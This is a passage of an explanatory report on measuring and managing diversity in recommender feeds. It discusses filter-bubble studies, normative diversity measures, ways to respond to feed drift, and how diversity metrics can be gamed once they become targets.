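The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues on Facebook, Reddit and X is one of the few that changed what people saw and measured their well-being. One of its five alternative feeds, assigned to 1,444 people, added news that matched their interests, drawn from 95 credible sources with varied political leanings. This feed reduced hostility between political camps. But the five feeds together had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

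This is a poor test of variety in general, because most of the feeds promoted particular kinds of post, such as constructive or bridging ones. The changes also did not reach people's phones, which would have diluted any effect on well-being. But the results show that a change can serve one goal and not another. A satisfaction survey would have measured the slightly worse experiences people reported, but not the fall in hostility.

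### The filter-bubble dispute

The writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for a feed so closely fitted to one person that other material disappears. The evidence for such bubbles is mixed. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review published in September 2026, finds that research supports the idea of narrower or unequal exposure more than that of complete enclosure. Researchers disagree partly because they compare different things. Evidence that each person's consumption is narrowing, for instance, does not show that people are becoming more alike.

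Some studies compare people who use a service with people who don't. Coavoux and Aussant (2025), in *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities*, conclude that streaming makes people's cultural consumption more varied, especially for television shows, but also widens the gap in variety between social groups. They suspect that streaming works mainly by changing the market, such as what is available, rather than how people experience culture. If so, their result is weak evidence about whether a given recommender narrows or broadens what existing subscribers watch.

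Results also depend on how people use a service. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 51 million plays by 8,639 French subscribers to the music service Deezer in 2019, and grouped the listeners by how they found their songs. Listeners in the largest group, which made up 62 percent of the total, typically chose 94 percent of their plays themselves and took 2 percent from algorithms. In another group, which made up 11 percent, algorithms typically supplied 58 percent of plays. If algorithms narrowed listening only in that smaller group, an average over all subscribers would barely change.

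Villermet and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different songs a person played by the number of plays. At the same level of activity, the people who chose nearly everything themselves repeated songs the most. Recommendations by algorithms and by Deezer's editors could also push variety in opposite directions, depending on the listener. The researchers therefore prefer the term "filter niches".

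This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Spotify study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that programmed listening was narrower than organic listening. The Spotify score measured how similar the songs were, while the Deezer one measured how often people repeated them. Someone who plays 50 different techno tracks once each scores as highly varied on Deezer's measure and highly specialised on Spotify's. Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025, *Scientific Reports*) likewise found that whether music listening looks like a filter bubble depends on the scale of analysis. An operator should therefore report variety at several levels, such as songs, artists and genres, before concluding that listening has narrowed.

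A clear trend over time doesn't show what caused it. Ge and colleagues cite a year-long study of new users of a short-video platform, whose viewing became steadily more uniform. But more accurate personalisation did not necessarily make the narrowing worse, and users' own narrow preferences were an important factor.

Widening people's exposure may not change what they think. Stray and colleagues note that an earlier Facebook experiment, which demoted posts from politically like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation. That weakens the claim that like-minded feeds are a main cause of polarisation, at least over a few months. Because the experiment was about political content, it is not evidence that a run of videos about self-harm is harmless.

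### Why a diversity measure involves a value judgement

The dispute can't be settled by measurement alone, because people disagree about what a varied feed is for. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, a Dutch legal scholar, connects the design of news recommenders to different ideas of democracy:

- In the liberal model, people pursue their own interests, so a good recommender helps them find what they want, even if that is narrow.
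- In the participatory model, citizens need shared knowledge of important issues, so their feeds should overlap.
- In the deliberative model, people weigh competing arguments, so a feed should present different views on an equal footing.
- In the critical model, a feed should make room for marginalised voices and for challenges to those in power.

A rise in between-user difference could thus be a success under the liberal model and a failure under the participatory one.

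Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) turned these ideas into a set of five measures called *RADio*. One compares the topics recommended to a person with the person's reading history, and another compares recommendations between users. The other three cover emotional tone, the balance of viewpoints and the presence of minority voices. Each measures how far one distribution is from another, usually with a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence that gives more weight to items near the top of the list.

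The result depends on the reference distribution. Suppose 50 percent of the public supports one position on a tax, 40 percent a second and 10 percent a third. One feed gives the positions 50, 40 and 10 percent of its space, and another gives them a third each. If the reference is public support and the order of items is ignored, the first feed has a divergence of 0, which is a perfect score, and the second has 0.043. If the reference is equal space, the scores are reversed. Entropy always scores the second feed higher, so an operator who uses it has in effect chosen equal space as the reference without discussing the choice.

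Music and shopping raise the same problem without the democratic theory. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use "popularity bias" for at least three things: how popular the recommended items are, how far recommendations concentrate on a few items, and how far they depart from the popularity of what a user normally chooses. If a service replaced hits with a wide range of obscure songs in everyone's recommendations, it would improve on the first two measures but get worse on the third for people who like hits. Little-known musicians might welcome this, but many listeners would not, so the operator has to decide whose interests the measure should represent.

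### Responding to an alert

How quickly to act depends on what the alert is about. If teenagers are getting long runs of self-harm videos at night, the operator should break up the runs before it knows the cause, because acting on a false alarm would do little harm. If the average effective number of topics has slipped from 5 to 4.8, the operator has time to investigate and ask users what they think.

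When a holdout points to a particular update, the operator can roll it back. This restores the old ranking rule, but people keep the accounts they followed in the meantime, and the model may still train on what they watched. Even a little new data can change a feed. In the sleep-reminder campaign studied by Luo and colleagues, the platform stopped boosting reminders for a user once one had appeared, and only 18 percent of the selected users received any, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The campaign still raised the whole selected group's average use for weeks. After a rollback, the operator should therefore keep measuring until the affected users again resemble the holdout, and consider leaving data from the period of drift out of training.

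Limiting repetition leaves the rest of the ranking alone, which makes it suitable for sensitive topics. But a rule against more than two similar videos in a row, the kind of limit TikTok's dispersion models might apply, would still let a topic fill two-thirds of a feed if every third video were about something else. The operator also needs to limit the topic's share of the feed over a longer period. Applying these limits to every topic would frustrate the guitar student.

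User controls avoid this by letting people decide. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a recommender that let users switch to a more varied mode. The click rate was 65.37 percent in the standard mode and 3.30 percentage points lower in the varied one. Over 53 days, the standard mode's click rate stayed between 65 and 67 percent, while the varied mode needed continual adjustment. The study concludes that variety works best as an option. The comparison is not entirely fair, since people chose when to switch and may have used the varied mode to look around, which would lead to fewer clicks. Controls also help only the people who use them, and someone who hasn't noticed their feed narrowing has no reason to look for them.

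Reranking, which reorders the list after the usual scoring, is the broadest response. A simple version gives each item the score

(1 − w) × relevance + w × variety bonus

Suppose a hit has a relevance of 0.9 and no bonus, while a niche song has a relevance of 0.6 and a bonus of 1. With w = 0.2, the hit ranks higher, with a score of 0.72 to the niche song's 0.68. With w = 0.4, the niche song ranks higher, with 0.76 to 0.54. A small change in the weight can therefore change a list substantially or not affect it.

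In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated the feedback loop with data on films, music and products to see whether such reordering keeps working over time. In each round, the model retrained and offered every user 30 items, and each user chose one. They tested xQuAD, a reranking method that promotes less popular items, and calibration, which reranks items to match the popularity of the user's past choices. Both could have lasting effects if their weight was well chosen.

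"Lasting" here means that the effects continued while the reranking was in use. The program applied it in every round, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company stopped reranking. The simulated users also picked from the list at random, with every item equally likely. Real people can ignore the unfamiliar songs, and if they do, a more varied list won't make their listening more varied.

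Schirmer and colleagues also favour matching each user's taste over reducing popularity for everyone. Their method, SPREE, estimates a user's preference for popular items and adjusts the model's internal calculations to match, without retraining. In tests on several datasets, it brought recommendations closer to users' tastes while preserving recommendation quality. After an alert, though, any method that matches recent behaviour could preserve the drift. If the recommender has steered someone towards hits for three months, their recent history will look like a natural taste for hits. The operator could instead use the person's history from the reference period, while allowing for changes the person clearly sought out.

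### When the measure becomes a target

Once a company trains its recommender to raise a diversity score, a higher score is no longer good evidence that consumption has improved. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value as evidence once people aim for it.

A recommender's diversity score can rise without benefiting users. If the listener with seven rock songs, two blues songs and a chant can now find only two of the rock songs, the effective number of genres rises 29 percent, from 2.23 to 2.87, even though they have lost half their music. A video feed can insert unrelated clips that people skip after five seconds, which some services count as watching. Creators can add rare tags to ordinary videos if the recommender rewards rarity, and a team under pressure to improve its figures can adopt finer categories, which raise the score without changing any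 recommendations.

The way a measure is defined can also allow this. Schirmer and colleagues criticise one that sorts songs into low, medium and high popularity and compares a listener's recommendations with their history. It can't detect changes within a group, so a recommender trained on it could move someone from moderately successful songs to worldwide hits if both count as "high". It also gives the same score to recommendations that are too popular and to ones that are too obscure by the same amount.

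Wang and colleagues' reward guards against one of these failures, because items that people ignore get no reward. But one of their signs of success, the number of topics people consumed, relied on the same topic labels as the reward, so a rise in it shows that the training did what the researchers set it to do. The enjoyment measure is better evidence because it did more than count topics. The researchers also tested a reward that made an item worth 11 times as much if the person returned to the homepage quickly. Visits rose, but they would also have risen if people had begun to check the app compulsively.

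The remedy is to keep at least one measure out of training and out of the targets of the teams that build the recommender. It should differ from the training measure in its labels as well as its formula. If training uses entropy over automatic topic labels, the withheld measure could use human labels for a random sample of videos, the distance between items, or survey answers about whether people want more of what they watched. When the training score rises by 10 percent and the withheld one doesn't change, the operator should check for skipped clips, missing favourites and changed labels before reporting success.

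A withheld measure also loses its value if the company uses it too often to choose between versions. If 20 versions of a recommender are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the true value, and the company will mistake that version for an improvement. It is safer to use the withheld measure only to reject a version that has already passed the other tests, and to confirm any surprising result on new users. A second classifier also needs its own labels, because one trained on the first classifier's output would repeat its mistakes, and the two scores would rise together even if viewing had not changed.
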